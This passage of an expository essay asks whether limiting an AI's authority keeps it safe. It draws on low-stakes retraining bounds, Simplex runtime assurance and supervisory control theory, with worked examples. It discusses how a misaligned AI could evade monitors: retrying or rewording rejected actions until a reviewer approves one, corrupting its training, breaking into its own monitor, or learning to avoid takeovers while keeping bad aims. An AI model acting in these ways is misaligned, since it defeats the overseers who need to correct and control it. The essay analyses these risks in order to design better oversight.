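Their total limit did not prevent bad behaviour either. When another language model compared transcripts, it preferred the base model's teacher to the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time, and to the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time. One reason is that the base model only imitates people. Cohen and colleagues doubted that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. The AI could therefore stay within 10 nats of the base model while departing much further from the people the base model imitates.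 The researchers argued that an imitator in an unfamiliar situation cannot confidently rule out simple behaviour it has never seen, and that an AI seeking reward will find and exploit this. They proposed an imitator that asks a person for help when it is unsure, but had no practical way to build one.

### Retraining before the harm adds up

If people can correct the AI as it works, a lean does not have to last for 10,000 choices. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano made this idea precise in 2021, when he defined a setting as low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. In such a setting, people care about the AI's average behavior over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. Restricting the AI's authority looks like a way to create such settings, although Christiano introduced them to separate one part of the alignment problem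 from the rest.

He stated the goal as a bound on how far the AI's total performance falls short of a well-aligned AI's. The shortfall should be at most a constant times ρk√T. Here T is the number of decisions the AI makes, and ρ is the largest difference that any one decision can make to the value people should expect, assuming that the AI decides well from then on. The delay before the lessons of one decision can affect the AI's behaviour, counted in decisions, is k.

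Without correction, an AI that errs the same way every time loses up to ρT, which grows as fast as the drift from choices that all push the same way. Under the bound, its total loss grows no faster than √T, like the drift from random choices. The average loss per decision therefore shrinks towards zero as the AI makes more decisions.

The delay k can undo this. Ignoring the constant, if each lesson takes effect at once, the bound over 10,000 decisions is 100ρ, a hundredth of the most the AI could lose. If each lesson takes a hundred decisions to arrive, the bound is 10,000ρ, which equals the maximum loss and so gives no protection. Over a million decisions, the same delay gives a bound of a tenth of the maximum. k increases when an AI makes decisions faster than people can collect data and retrain it, even if each decision stays as small as before.

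Christiano expected retraining to work because the AI learns from the decisions it actually faces. When circumstances change, it may do badly for a while, but developers train it on the new cases and it adapts. Because each decision matters little, the mistakes in the meantime are tolerable. Mathematicians have proved bounds that grow with √T for gradient descent, the standard training method, when the function it minimises is convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys where the method could get stuck). Neural networks do not satisfy that condition. Christiano thought something similar would hold for them anyway, if one compares the AI with the best model that training could have found, but he offered this as a plausible argument and did not claim a proof.

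The argument also assumes that people can always retrain the AI, so it does not cover an AI that quickly corrupts its own training or seizes resources. It assumes, too, that developers train on the right objective. Strictly speaking, they would need to know how much each decision helped or hurt. Christiano acknowledged that they cannot know this, because the answer may depend on facts that nobody will learn for years. He chose the low-stakes setting because it isolates the problem of finding a good objective.

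For the tram report, the objective might be the editor's rating of each edit. If the editor likes vivid sentences, and the tram's benefits are easier to describe vividly than its costs, edits that favour the tram will get better ratings. Retraining would then strengthen the AI's lean towards the tram. An AI that began by favouring the tram 55% of the time might end up favouring it nearly every time, even though every round of training worked as intended.

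Christiano imagined a low-stakes world with so many safeguards that any big change had to happen in tiny pieces spread over thousands of days. He conceded that even this world could get steadily worse if people could not understand the pieces. His bound shows how people could stop drift that they can score, but it doesn't protect against the auditor's problem, which is drift in a direction that nobody can score.

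### Approving every step

Well before modern AI, economists and philosophers were debating whether people who understand and approve each step are protected from the combined effect of all the steps.

Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) retells an example used by the Cornell economist Alfred Kahn. In the 1950s, a passenger railway was the only reliable way to reach Ithaca, New York, in all weathers. It was slow and uncomfortable, so people often went by car, bus or plane when they could. The railway did not earn enough to continue, so it closed the line in May 1959, to the travellers' dismay. They had only chosen how to make individual journeys, without ever being asked whether Ithaca should have a train.

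In *The tyranny of small decisions* (1966), Kahn argued that a hundred small choices can add up to a large outcome that the same people would have rejected in a vote. Part of the trouble in Ithaca was that the railway could charge only for journeys. If 5,000 residents would each have paid $20 a year just to know that a train would run in a snowstorm, the line was worth $100,000 a year more than its ticket sales showed. When residents chose to drive on a sunny day, that choice did not reflect how much they valued having the train in a snowstorm.

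The editor is in a better position than the travellers because there is only one editor. No single traveller could have saved the line by taking the train more often, but the editor can read the finished report and reject it. This helps only if the editor treats the finished report as a separate decision, because approving three hundred single edits does not amount to approving the report, just as buying thousands of bus tickets did not amount to voting to close the railway.

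A thought experiment published by the philosopher Warren Quinn in 1990 involves only one person. A man agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through his body. It has an off setting and a thousand settings above it, each so close to the last that he cannot feel the difference. Once a week he may compare the settings and then, if he likes, move up by one and receive $10,000. He can never move down. Each week the money seems worth it, since the extra pain is too small to notice. By the end he has $10 million and is in such agony that he would gladly return it all to go back to the off setting.

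Quinn's self-torturer reviews and understands every step, and has nobody else to blame. Quinn argued that he should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it, even though one more step will look like a good bargain when he gets there. For the editor, this means deciding before the work starts how far the report may move, and not reconsidering that limit each time a harmless edit comes along.

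Others denied that every step can be as harmless as it looks. Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy argued in 1997 that a step may raise the pain the man should expect even if he cannot feel the difference in a single comparison. Alex Voorhoeve and Ken Binmore argued in 2006 that the story would contradict itself if no step ever made a perceptible difference. Suppose setting 10 feels the same as setting 0 (off), but setting 11 does not. The man can then tell 10 from 11 by comparing each with 0. Likewise, edit 140 of a report may look harmless beside draft 139, but an editor who compares both drafts with the original has a better chance of noticing that the report has started to become biased.

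It does not solve the puzzle, because a difference can be perceptible and still seem too small to turn down $10,000 for. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman proposed in 2012 that the man's real aim, a life without much pain, is vague, so no single step defeats it, although enough steps together will. He may therefore take any given step without being irrational, as long as he stops in time. On this view, he has no reason to refuse this week's step in particular. Similarly, an editor who waits for an edit that deserves to be refused on its own merits may approve all three hundred.

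## How Simplex runtime assurance limits an untrusted controller

Unproven software that flies an aircraft or steers a robot may issue ten commands a second, and nearly all of them look harmless. Engineers therefore judge each command by the state it would leave the machine in. If no reliable backup could recover the machine from that state, they reject the command, however small it is.

Runtime assurance means checking an untrusted controller while it runs and replacing it when it nears an unsafe state. The best-known design is Simplex, which Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described in a 2001 article. Simplex's guarantee does not depend on the untrusted controller's aims, so it is directly relevant to the strong version of the claim, that restricting an AI's authority makes it safe even if it has bad aims.

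### Sorting a list with a program nobody trusts

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the idea with two sorting programs. One is bubble sort, which repeatedly swaps neighbouring items that are out of order. It is slow but simple enough to prove correct. The other is fast but too complicated for anyone to prove correct. For a million items, bubble sort may need about 500 billion comparisons, while a good fast method needs about 20 million.

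Sha lets the fast program run first, but a small verified component allows it only to rearrange the items, not to add, delete or change any. When the program finishes, the system checks the order in one pass through the list. If the check fails or the program takes too long, the system uses bubble sort instead.

Without the ban on changing items, the fast program could pass the check by replacing every item with zero, because a list of a million zeros is in order. With the ban, the check and the timer, the final list is correct whatever the fast program does, though a saboteur could still waste some time. Sha notes that the proof would hold even if the "program" were a person sorting by hand.

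This works because checking that a list is sorted is far easier than sorting it. Steering a machine is harder to check, because when an autopilot moves the rudder by two degrees, there may be no way to tell whether that was the correct command. Sha's answer was to check only whether the aircraft will still be recoverable afterwards. The system rejects any command that might lead to instability and allows every other command, even if it may be incorrect.

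### The safe region

A Simplex system has an advanced controller, which is capable but unverified and normally runs the machine. It also has a fallback controller, which is simple and verified. A monitor chooses which controller is in charge so that the machine stays in the safe region, the set of states from which the fallback controller can still keep it safe.

The untrusted part can be a person. After surgery, some patients give themselves morphine by pressing a button. Sha points out that nobody can verify a patient, so the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does. He also cites the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main flight controller and a simpler secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The main controller is supposed to keep the aircraft in states that the secondary one could handle.

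Sha used a simple model to argue against the alternative of building several sophisticated controllers and taking a majority vote. Foo reproduces the model in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of lecture slides on the 2001 article. In the model, reliability falls exponentially as a program gets more complex or as its developers put in less effort. Suppose a team can write a program with a 90% chance of completing a mission without failure. If the team splits into three groups that each write their own version, each version has only a 73% chance. A majority vote then succeeds about 82% of the time, even if the versions fail independently. Copying an AI model takes little effort, so the team doesn't have to split, but the copies are likely to make the same mistakes.

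The safe region has to be smaller than the set of acceptable states, because the monitor has to act while the fallback controller can still keep the system in an acceptable state. Foo gives the example of a driver who brakes too late to avoid hitting a wall.

Engineers often describe the safe region as an ellipsoid, the set of states x for which xᵀPx is at most 1. The vector x lists the difference between each measured quantity and its target, and P is a table of weights for the squares and products of those differences. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues, 2017) describes how to find P. Engineers approximate the machine with linear equations, write the safety limits as linear constraints, and use an optimisation program to find P and a fallback controller together. Every state in the ellipsoid then respects the limits. Under the fallback controller, xᵀPx keeps falling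 until the machine reaches its target, so xᵀPx is a Lyapunov function. A machine that is inside the ellipsoid when the fallback controller takes over therefore never leaves it.

For a small example, imagine a trolley on a track that ends one metre to either side of the centre. Let p be its distance to the right of the centre in metres, and v its speed to the right in metres per second. Suppose the fallback controller accelerates the trolley by −p − 2v, which pulls it towards the centre and damps its motion. One suitable P gives:

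xᵀPx = 1.5p² + pv + 0.5v²

Under the fallback controller, this quantity changes at the rate −(p² + v²), so it falls until the trolley is at rest in the centre. It also equals p² + 0.5(p + v)², so it is never less than p². As long as it is at most 1, the trolley has not passed either end of the track.

When the trolley is half a metre to the right of the centre and moving left at 1 m/s, it scores 0.375 and is well inside the ellipsoid. If it is moving right from the same place at the same speed, it scores 1.375 and is outside, so the monitor should already have taken over. The fallback controller would still have stopped the trolley at about 0.77 metres, short of the end, so the ellipsoid leaves out some states from which the machine could recover.

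That caution reduces performance but not safety, and engineers accept it because they usually cannot determine the exact region. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, which describes a 2025 system with a deep-learning controller, notes that nobody can write down the exact region for a nonlinear system, so engineers must estimate it numerically. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes the same trade-off for a fixed ellipsoid, which is quick to check but conservative for nonlinear machines.

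Once engineers have the region, the switching rule can be very short. *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008) describes a rod balanced on a moving cart, with a tighter region inside the one from which the rod is recoverable. The advanced controller runs the cart while the rod is in the tighter region, and the fallback controller runs it otherwise. According to Foo, Sha's group put such a device online and let people upload their own control software, including deliberately buggy software. The system took back control before the rod fell.

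### Stopping before a wall

Suppose a car approaches a wall at 20 m/s. The fallback controller only brakes, with a deceleration of 5 m/s². The monitor checks the car every 0.1 seconds, and between checks the advanced controller might accelerate at up to 2 m/s².

Braking from 20 m/s takes 40 metres, but the monitor must take over when the car is about 42.8 metres from the wall. Before the next check, the car could travel another 2.01 metres and reach 20.2 m/s, and stopping from that speed takes 40.80 metres.

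*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) gives the general condition for robots among stationary obstacles, with a proof developed in verification software. The advanced controller may continue only if the distance to the obstacle is greater than:

v²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

Here v is the speed, b the braking power, A the greatest acceleration and ε the longest time between checks. The first term is the ordinary braking distance, and the second allows for whatever happens before the next check. The car in the example would have to stay about 11.4 metres away at 10 m/s and about 94 metres away at 30 m/s.

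If the car passes a check, the rule leaves enough room that nothing the advanced controller does in the next tenth of a second can make the car unable to stop in time. At the next check, the monitor applies the same test to the new speed and distance. The car could crash only if it lost the ability to stop in time between two checks, and the same argument rules that out however many checks there are.

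A step limit does not give this protection. In this example, no single choice can add more than 0.2 m/s to the car's speed, which a passenger would barely notice, but a hundred such choices take the car from rest to 20 m/s in ten seconds. If the wall is 100 metres away, the car hits it at that speed. Simplex limits the state the choices lead to, so if the model and the sensors are right, no sequence of small choices can cause a crash, even if the advanced controller is trying to hit the wall.

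The step limit is still useful here because the point at which the monitor must take over depends on how much can change between checks. If the car could accelerate at 20 m/s² instead of 2, the margin beyond the 40-metre braking distance would grow from 2.8 metres to 10.5. Less frequent checks also increase the margin. With one check a second, the monitor would have to take over at 69.4 metres. Although the safety comes from the monitor, keeping choices small lets it intervene later and so leaves the advanced controller more freedom.

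The safety also depends on the brakes and the distance sensor. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s², a monitor that assumes 5 m/s² may let the car hit the wall at about 9 m/s. If the distance sensor reads one metre too long, the car may hit it at about 3 m/s. The 2016 proof does not show whether its model matches a real robot. For moving obstacles, it guarantees only that the robot will have stopped before any contact, so an obstacle can still run into the robot.

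Engineers can reduce these risks by making the system cautious when its information is poor. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018) added an uncertainty monitor that can also trigger the switch, which lets the system handle some physical failures. In a laboratory where model cars sometimes collided, Crenshaw changed the vision system to output a confidence level for each car's location, so that cars could stop when their locations were unclear.

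The guarantee also depends on the computer that runs the monitor. Abdi and colleagues note that the original design protects only against faults in the advanced controller, so an operating system crash could disable the fallback controller too. They addressed this by restarting the whole computer from read-only memory, fast enough that the machine it controls never goes without a command for too long. They also had the fallback controller issue its command first in every cycle. The advanced controller's command replaces it only if the monitor approves, so the safe command stays in place if the monitor fails silently.

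### Controllers that learn and fallbacks nobody has verified

In the original design, once the fallback controller takes over, it stays in control until someone intervenes. This is safe, but a robot that brakes at the first difficulty and then waits for an engineer isn't very useful. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) added a way to return control to an advanced controller that is a neural network. While the fallback controller runs the machine, the system repeatedly computes what the network would have done, simulates the result, and retrains the network with a large penalty for any action that would have led out of the safe region. The network regains control when the machine is far enough from the edge of that region, or when a simulation shows that the fallback controller would not have to take over again soon.

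In a simulation of a rover crossing a field of obstacles, the monitor took over 456 times in 10,000 runs, and the network trained during those takeovers. After this training, out of 1,000 test runs, the number in which the network would have triggered a takeover fell from 100 to 8, and the number in which it reached the target rose from 865 to 970.

In a related experiment with a balancing rod, researchers replaced each unsafe action with a safe one and trained the network only on the replacement. The network then chose an unsafe action in all 1,000 test runs. It did so in none when they penalised the unsafe action instead. A monitor that corrects a controller without penalising it may therefore leave the controller just as dangerous once the monitor is removed.

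The retraining improves performance, but the safety guarantee doesn't depend on it. This is fortunate, because the retraining teaches the network to avoid takeovers by the backup controller, and an AI with bad aims could learn to do that while keeping those aims.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that doesn't need a verified fallback controller. The monitor always stores one complete plan that it has already checked, such as "brake, then stay still". At each step, the advanced controller proposes a command, and an unverified fallback controller proposes a plan for what to do afterwards. The monitor simulates the command followed by the plan. If the machine would stay safe for ever, the new plan replaces the stored one and the command goes ahead. If not, or if the simulation takes too long,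 the machine follows the stored plan.

The machine therefore always has a safe plan, provided it started with one, the monitor is correct and the model of the machine is accurate. The proof does not show that the machine will get anything done, since a monitor that rejects every new plan also keeps it safe. Mehmood and colleagues proved separately that the advanced controller keeps full control if its commands are always recoverable and the other two parts work as well as possible.

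In simulations, F-16 fighters flew towards one another across a circle, controlled by neural networks adapted from a collision-avoidance system for pairs of aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them come within 175 feet of each other. With the monitor, which required a separation of at least 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. With fifteen aircraft, the networks alone caused a collision, and with the monitor the closest approach was 1,500.5 feet, six inches more than required. Such a system can leave almost no margin beyond its limit, so people who want more than 1,500 feet of separation have to set a higher limit.

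The starting plan was for every aircraft to circle forever, which is safe only if they never run out of fuel. Mehmood and colleagues suggest that for real aircraft, circling could give people time to intervene.

### A system that pulls fighter jets up

The clearest success in service is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force has used on F-16s since 2014. It has the parts of a Simplex system, with the pilot as the advanced controller. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, which developed it with Lockheed Martin, the system uses GPS and a digital terrain map to compare the aircraft's projected path with the ground. It automatically flies a recovery manoeuvre at the last instant before a collision becomes unavoidable.

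The system deliberately waits until the last instant because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose. Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's fighters, lists activating only when necessary among the system's requirements. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* describes a case in which a pilot from an allied country lost consciousness during a training manoeuvre. The system rolled the aircraft upright, and the pilot survived.

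The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* puts the count at 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, and the laboratory says the system can prevent 98% of such crashes. The F-35 has had the system since 2019, and Aviation Week reports that the Navy will begin fitting it to two more aircraft types.

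These figures are good evidence that a monitor can rescue a controller that fails without warning. They are weaker evidence about a controller with bad aims, because pilots do not want to hit the ground and do not search for gaps in the terrain map. Auto GCAS also protects against only one kind of accident. It does not prevent collisions between aircraft, so the Air Force had to develop another system for those. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) describes work to combine the two systems.

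### When the controller can try again

Many AI systems propose several actions, or propose another when the monitor rejects the first. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) showed in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* that this can get an unsafe action past a monitor that seems reliable. Suppose the monitor wrongly approves 5% of unsafe actions, and the advanced controller submits only unsafe actions, one at a time, until the monitor approves one. If the monitor's errors are independent, the chance that it approves an unsafe action within k attempts is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which is 40% for ten attempts and 92% for fifty.

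The result depends on how the monitor's errors are related:

| Unsafe actions tried | All errors coincide | Errors independent | No two errors coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 5% | 40% | 50% |
| 20 | 5% | 64% | 100% |
| 50 | 5% | 92% | 100% |

The controller doesn't need to be hostile. It only has to keep trying, as many AI systems do by design.

Wan and colleagues fix this by having the monitor calculate the whole set of acceptable actions before it considers any proposal. In the braking example, if the car is 42.5 metres from the wall at 20 m/s, the monitor can calculate that any acceleration up to about 1.2 m/s² leaves the car able to stop. If the advanced controller then proposes 2 m/s² fifty times, the monitor will reject it every time. The whole set may be wrong if the monitor has the distance wrong, but there is only one chance of error instead of fifty.

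They proved that, in the worst case, the chance that the machine carries out an unsafe proposal equals the chance that the approved set contains at least one unsafe action, which makes the safety of the whole set the right thing to certify. In that worst case, the advanced controller may know the machine's true state, see every measurement error and plan across time. Developers can replace the controller halfway through a run without changing the guarantee. But the controller must not be able to bypass the monitor or enlarge the approved set through what it reports. For example, a rule that skips the check when the AI reports high confidence would let a hostile AI avoid the check by claiming to be confident.

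For a whole run, Wan and colleagues bound the chance of a safety violation by:

Γ + ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T + η

Γ is the chance that the machine's true state ever falls outside the monitor's range of possible states. Each ε is the chance that, at one step, the monitor approves a set containing something unsafe for a state in that range. η covers flaws in the original safety case, such as a fallback controller that doesn't work as its designers believed.

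The ε terms can add up just as small edits do. If each is one in a million, they sum to 0.1% over a thousand steps. Over a million steps they sum to 1, and the bound is uninformative because every probability is at most 1. A monitor that checks ten times a second reaches a million steps in about 28 hours. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one in that time would be about 63%.

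Wan and colleagues avoid the sum by making the approval step a fixed calculation that is correct by construction, so every ε is zero and only Γ and η remain. Γ is then a single allowance for the whole run, an idea that is useful well beyond Simplex, but it has to cover all the measurements together. If a monitor has 13 independent measurements and gives each a range that contains the true value 95% of the time, all 13 ranges are right only about 51% of the time. The original Simplex is the special case in which the monitor measures the state perfectly and checks one command at a time, which leaves only η.

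### States the monitor cannot tell apart

Some monitors cannot be made reliable, because the evidence they would need isn't there. Suppose an action is safe in one situation and unsafe in another. Let β be the chance that the monitor refuses it in the safe situation, and α the chance that the monitor approves a set containing something unsafe in the other. Let δ measure how well the available evidence separates the two, from 0 if they look identical to 1 if they never look alike. Wan and colleagues proved that:

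α + β + δ ≥ 1

Anthropic's hacking exercises with an open internet connection had this structure. When a sealed test and the real internet look almost the same to a monitor, with δ at 0.1, a monitor that allows the break-in in 90% of sealed tests will also allow it at least 80% of the time on the real internet. Anthropic's monitor could have used its evidence better, but no monitor can get around this limit. Supervisory control theory for discrete-event systems has an older, all-or-nothing version of the same condition.

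People can still act safely when they can't tell which of the two situations they are in. They can rule one out in advance, for instance by sealing the network, or allow only actions that are safe in both. If no action is safe in both, the monitor has to switch to the fallback controller.

### What a language-model agent would need

Wan and colleagues say their theorem covers controllers such as planners built on language models. But they take the set of safe actions and the safety case for the fallback as given. These come from physics for a car, while for an agent that edits files, runs commands and sends emails, somebody has to supply them before the guarantee applies.

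This is possible for some tasks. When Timothy B. Lee let a coding agent work in a single directory, the safe region was roughly "every file outside this directory is unchanged". The operating system could enforce that without understanding any command, and a backup copy of the directory would have served as a fallback. As long as the agent could not break out of the directory, it could have made many small changes there without affecting anything outside it.

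The comparison weakens as the agent gets more tools. Wan and colleagues' theorem assumes that every action passes through a single checkpoint, and they warn that the analysis would have to be redone for several checkpoints on separate channels. An agent with a terminal, a browser and an email account has at least three ways to act. Sha also required that the advanced controller be unable to corrupt the fallback controller or the software that protects it. A flight controller would not try to do this, but an AI that can break into computers might break into its own monitor.

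Developers often use a second language model to approve or reject each action that an agent proposes. This resembles Simplex but lacks its guarantee. The reviewing model has some error rate for each proposal, so the figures of 40% and 92% apply to it if its errors are independent. Wan and colleagues write that statistical screening of actions one at a time "is not a gate". Such a reviewer may still catch many mistakes, but its record on ordinary mistakes is little evidence of how well it would stop an agent that keeps rewording a bad proposal until it passes.

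### Harms without a boundary, and tasks without a fallback

Simplex can handle harm that builds up, as long as engineers can measure it. A morphine pump can add up the doses given over the past few hours and treat the total as part of its state. A patient who presses the button too often then reaches a boundary, even though each dose was small.

The tram report has no such measure, although it has an excellent fallback because the editor can always publish the neutral draft from the night before. A monitor could easily limit something it can count, such as the number of words about buses, but an AI that favoured the tram would stay within the limit and mislead the council in some other way.

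Even a perfect boundary prevents only the harms its designers had in mind. Inside the safe region, the advanced controller can pursue any goal. For example, a self-driving car that can never hit a wall can still take its passenger to the wrong town.

Other tasks are easy to measure but have no safe fallback. Phan and colleagues also tested their design on a simulated artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. The pump cannot take insulin back, so the fallback controller can only switch it off. The monitor therefore had to act before the dose that would cause dangerously low blood sugar. After retraining, the controller never reached an unrecoverable state in 1,000 test runs, but "unrecoverable" referred only to low blood sugar. People with type 1 diabetes need insulin to live, so leaving the pump off would eventually cause dangerously high blood sugar.

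Switching off at least gives the patient some hours. If an agent stops halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new system, there may not be even that much time, because doctors may be unable to use either the old system or the new one.

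## What a supervisor can guarantee by forbidding actions

An agent that moves a hospital's records may have no safe fallback, but people can still forbid some of its actions before it takes them. Supervisory control theory is the study of what a supervisor can guarantee only by forbidding actions. Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham founded it in the 1980s, and their main paper was *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (1987).

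In this theory, the "plant" is whatever produces events, such as a factory, or an AI agent together with the computers it uses. After each event, the supervisor may disable some of the events that could come next, but it never chooses which of the remaining ones occurs. Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018), in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, explain that the founders used the word "supervisor" rather than "controller" because a controller normally forces things to happen.

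Supervisory control theory describes restricted authority mathematically. People decide in advance which sequences of events are acceptable, and the plant (the supervised system, here the AI) makes every remaining choice. The guarantees cover every sequence the plant could produce under supervision, so they hold whatever the AI's aims are.

### When a one-word edit is too dangerous

An event is controllable if the supervisor can disable it. Events that it can't disable, such as a machine breaking down or a person changing their mind, are uncontrollable.

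Suppose the tram report gives the cost as "a provisional 900 million". The city's website will publish the file during the night, and nobody can stop it or predict when. The agent can delete the word "provisional" and can put it back. The only rule is that the estimate must not appear online without that word.

Deleting the word doesn't break the rule, because the report is still unpublished. But the website might publish the report before the agent restores the word, so the supervisor has to forbid the deletion, even though it is small and reversible, and even if the agent means to undo it a second later.

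To state the general condition, let L be the set of all histories that the plant can produce. Let K be the set of acceptable histories, including every earlier stage of each one, and let Σᵤ be the set of uncontrollable events. K is controllable if:

KΣᵤ ∩ L ⊆ K

In words, if the plant can follow an acceptable history with an uncontrollable event, the resulting history must be acceptable too. In their 1989 survey, *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, Ramadge and Wonham state that a supervisor can hold the plant to exactly K if and only if K is nonempty and meets this condition. The rule for the tram report fails the condition because "delete" is an acceptable history and "delete, publish" is not, yet the supervisor can't prevent "publish" once "delete" has happened.

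When K fails the condition, a supervisor can safely allow only a smaller set of histories. The union of controllable subsets of K is also controllable, so K always contains a single largest controllable subset. A supervisor that enforces this subset is the least restrictive safe one. *On the Supremal Controllable Sublanguage of a Given Language*, also by Wonham and Ramadge, shows how to compute this subset when the plant and the rule have finitely many states. Roughly, the procedure removes every history from which an uncontrollable event could lead outside the set, and repeats until no such history remains. In the tram example, the only option left is to wait and then publish the original wording.

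The repetition matters because removing one step can make an earlier step unsafe. If saving the file sometimes triggered a script that deleted the word, the supervisor would have to forbid saving. Under the theory, an action is therefore safe to leave to the AI if people could still prevent any harm that might follow from it. This gives a way to draw the line between coarse and fine choices that doesn't depend on a choice's size or its level in the plan.

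### A release that nobody can stop

In October 2026, Chao Gu and Quanyan Zhu applied the theory to AI agents in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*. They modelled an agent that writes a software patch, has it tested and approved, and releases it to users. An incident can freeze releases at any moment, and nothing may go live during a freeze.

In the first design, once the agent started a release, the company's servers completed it automatically. An incident could occur between the start and the completion, so any safe supervisor had to forbid the agent from ever starting a release. Labelling the completion as an event the supervisor could stop, with the model otherwise unchanged, yielded a supervisor that allowed releases. That supervisor would have been unsafe in reality, because it could not have stopped the servers from completing a release.

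They solved this by changing the plant, splitting the release into two phases with a separate "publish" step that the supervisor could refuse. The agent could then release software safely. The same remedy works for the tram report. If the website needs the supervisor's approval before publishing, the agent can safely delete and restore words any number of times.

A supervisor that forbids everything is often safe, but the work never gets done. Ramadge and Wonham therefore mark some histories as completed tasks, and call a supervised system non-blocking if every history it can produce could still continue to a completed task. Non-blocking only keeps completion possible, because a supervisor can't make an AI finish. To keep the hospital's system non-blocking, the supervisor must not let the agent start moving records if it might later have to forbid the rest of the move.

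This requirement can have awkward results, as in Gu and Zhu's first design. Approving a release that could never happen would have left the task stuck, so the computed supervisor prevented the human reviewer from approving. When they more realistically treated test results and the reviewer's decision as uncontrollable, no safe non-blocking supervisor existed.

Two sensible rules can also block a task together when neither does so alone. During the hospital's move to new records, one rule might forbid the agent to delete the old records until staff have checked the new ones. Another might forbid staff to open the new records while the old ones exist.

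### Counting to three

Suppose an agent may make at most three bank transfers. No fixed list of permitted actions can enforce this. If transfers are on the list, the agent can make a fourth, and if they aren't, it can't make a first. The supervisor has to remember how many transfers the agent has made, and for this it needs an automaton, a simple machine that is always in one of several states and changes state when an event occurs:

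| State | Transfers so far | Is another transfer permitted? | State after a transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Yes | 1 |
| 1 | One | Yes | 2 |
| 2 | Two | Yes | 3 |
| 3 | Three | No | – |

Every other event leaves the state unchanged. The supervisor needs at least four states because it must allow three more transfers at the start, then two, then one, then none. When Ramadge and Wonham first submitted their theory, an anonymous reviewer for a leading journal said that finite automata "have no place in control engineering".

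This automaton limits only the total number of transfers, so an agent that chooses the amounts can empty the account with one transfer. To limit the money as well, the supervisor must add up the amounts. An automaton needs 1,001 states to enforce a limit of 1,000 euros, counted in whole euros, although a program would store only the running total.

The supervisor must also count an action when it starts if nobody can stop it afterwards. In one of Ramadge and Wonham's examples, two machines put parts into a buffer with limited space. Once a machine starts on a part, nobody can stop it from delivering the part. To prevent an overflow, the supervisor therefore subtracts the number of machines at work from the number of empty places, and lets no machine start when the result is zero. If bank transfers take a day to go through and nobody can cancel them, the supervisor should likewise count requests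 instead of completed payments. Under the limit of three, it would have to forbid a standing order that nobody could cancel, because that one action leads to any number of transfers.

Some totals have no fixed maximum. For example, a company might allow one release per approval, however many approvals people give. No finite automaton can enforce this rule in general, because the number of unused approvals can grow without limit. Gu and Zhu instead use a Petri net, a model in which events add and remove tokens. Each approval adds a token and each release removes one. Many systems record only that a task is "approved", and an agent could use that record to justify a second release.

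Developers have begun to build this kind of memory into the software around agents. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) describes a checker that stores the information its rules require about earlier steps, so it doesn't have to reread the whole history. *RATION* (2026) describes a monitor that keeps running totals and blocks any action that would break an explicit limit. When an agent reaches a threshold for unusual behaviour, however, the monitor only prompts it to reconsider and then raises the threshold by half. After ten interventions, a threshold of 100 would have risen to almost 5,800, so the threshold would slow an agent down more than it would limit the total.

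A supervisor that relied only on memory of past actions would have allowed the dangerous edit to the tram report. *Sapien* (2026) presents a system in which an agent may take an action only if its history, with that action added, is the beginning of some permitted sequence. Deleting "provisional" passes this test because "delete, restore, publish" is a permitted sequence. Whoever writes the policy would have to realise that the website might publish the report before the word is restored, and rule out the deletion by hand. The controllability calculation finds such cases automatically, provided that someone has listed the uncontrollable events.

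### Histories that look the same

So far the supervisor has seen every event. Now suppose it controls publication and can lock the passenger forecast, but can't see whether the agent has swapped an unlocked forecast for another. The editor doesn't mind a swap in a draft, but a swapped forecast must not be published.

The supervisor should allow publication if the agent has made no swap and forbid it if the agent has made one, but it can't do both because the two histories look the same to it. A rule K is observable if this conflict never arises. Let P(s) be what the supervisor sees of a history s. If P(s) = P(s′), there must be no event that is acceptable after s but possible and unacceptable after s′. A supervisor with a limited view can enforce exactly K if and only if K is controllable and observable. The inequality of Wan and colleagues extends this idea to situations that are hard, but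 not impossible, to tell apart.

The supervisor has two safe options. It can lock the forecast and allow publication, or leave the forecast unlocked and forbid publication. Loosening either option risks putting a swapped forecast online, and each allows something the other forbids. So when a supervisor has a limited view, there may be no single least restrictive version of it, and people have to decide which freedom they value more. That is easy for the tram report, but Wonham and colleagues point out that in general a designer would not know where to look for even one such option.

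Poor observation also makes counting much less useful. Suppose the editor wants three hundred edits and would tolerate three that favour the tram. A supervisor that can't tell those three from neutral edits has to stop the agent after three edits of any kind, because all of them might have favoured the tram. An automaton can enforce a total limit on slant only if something can recognise slant, which was also the auditor's difficulty.

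### A manager who sees only summaries

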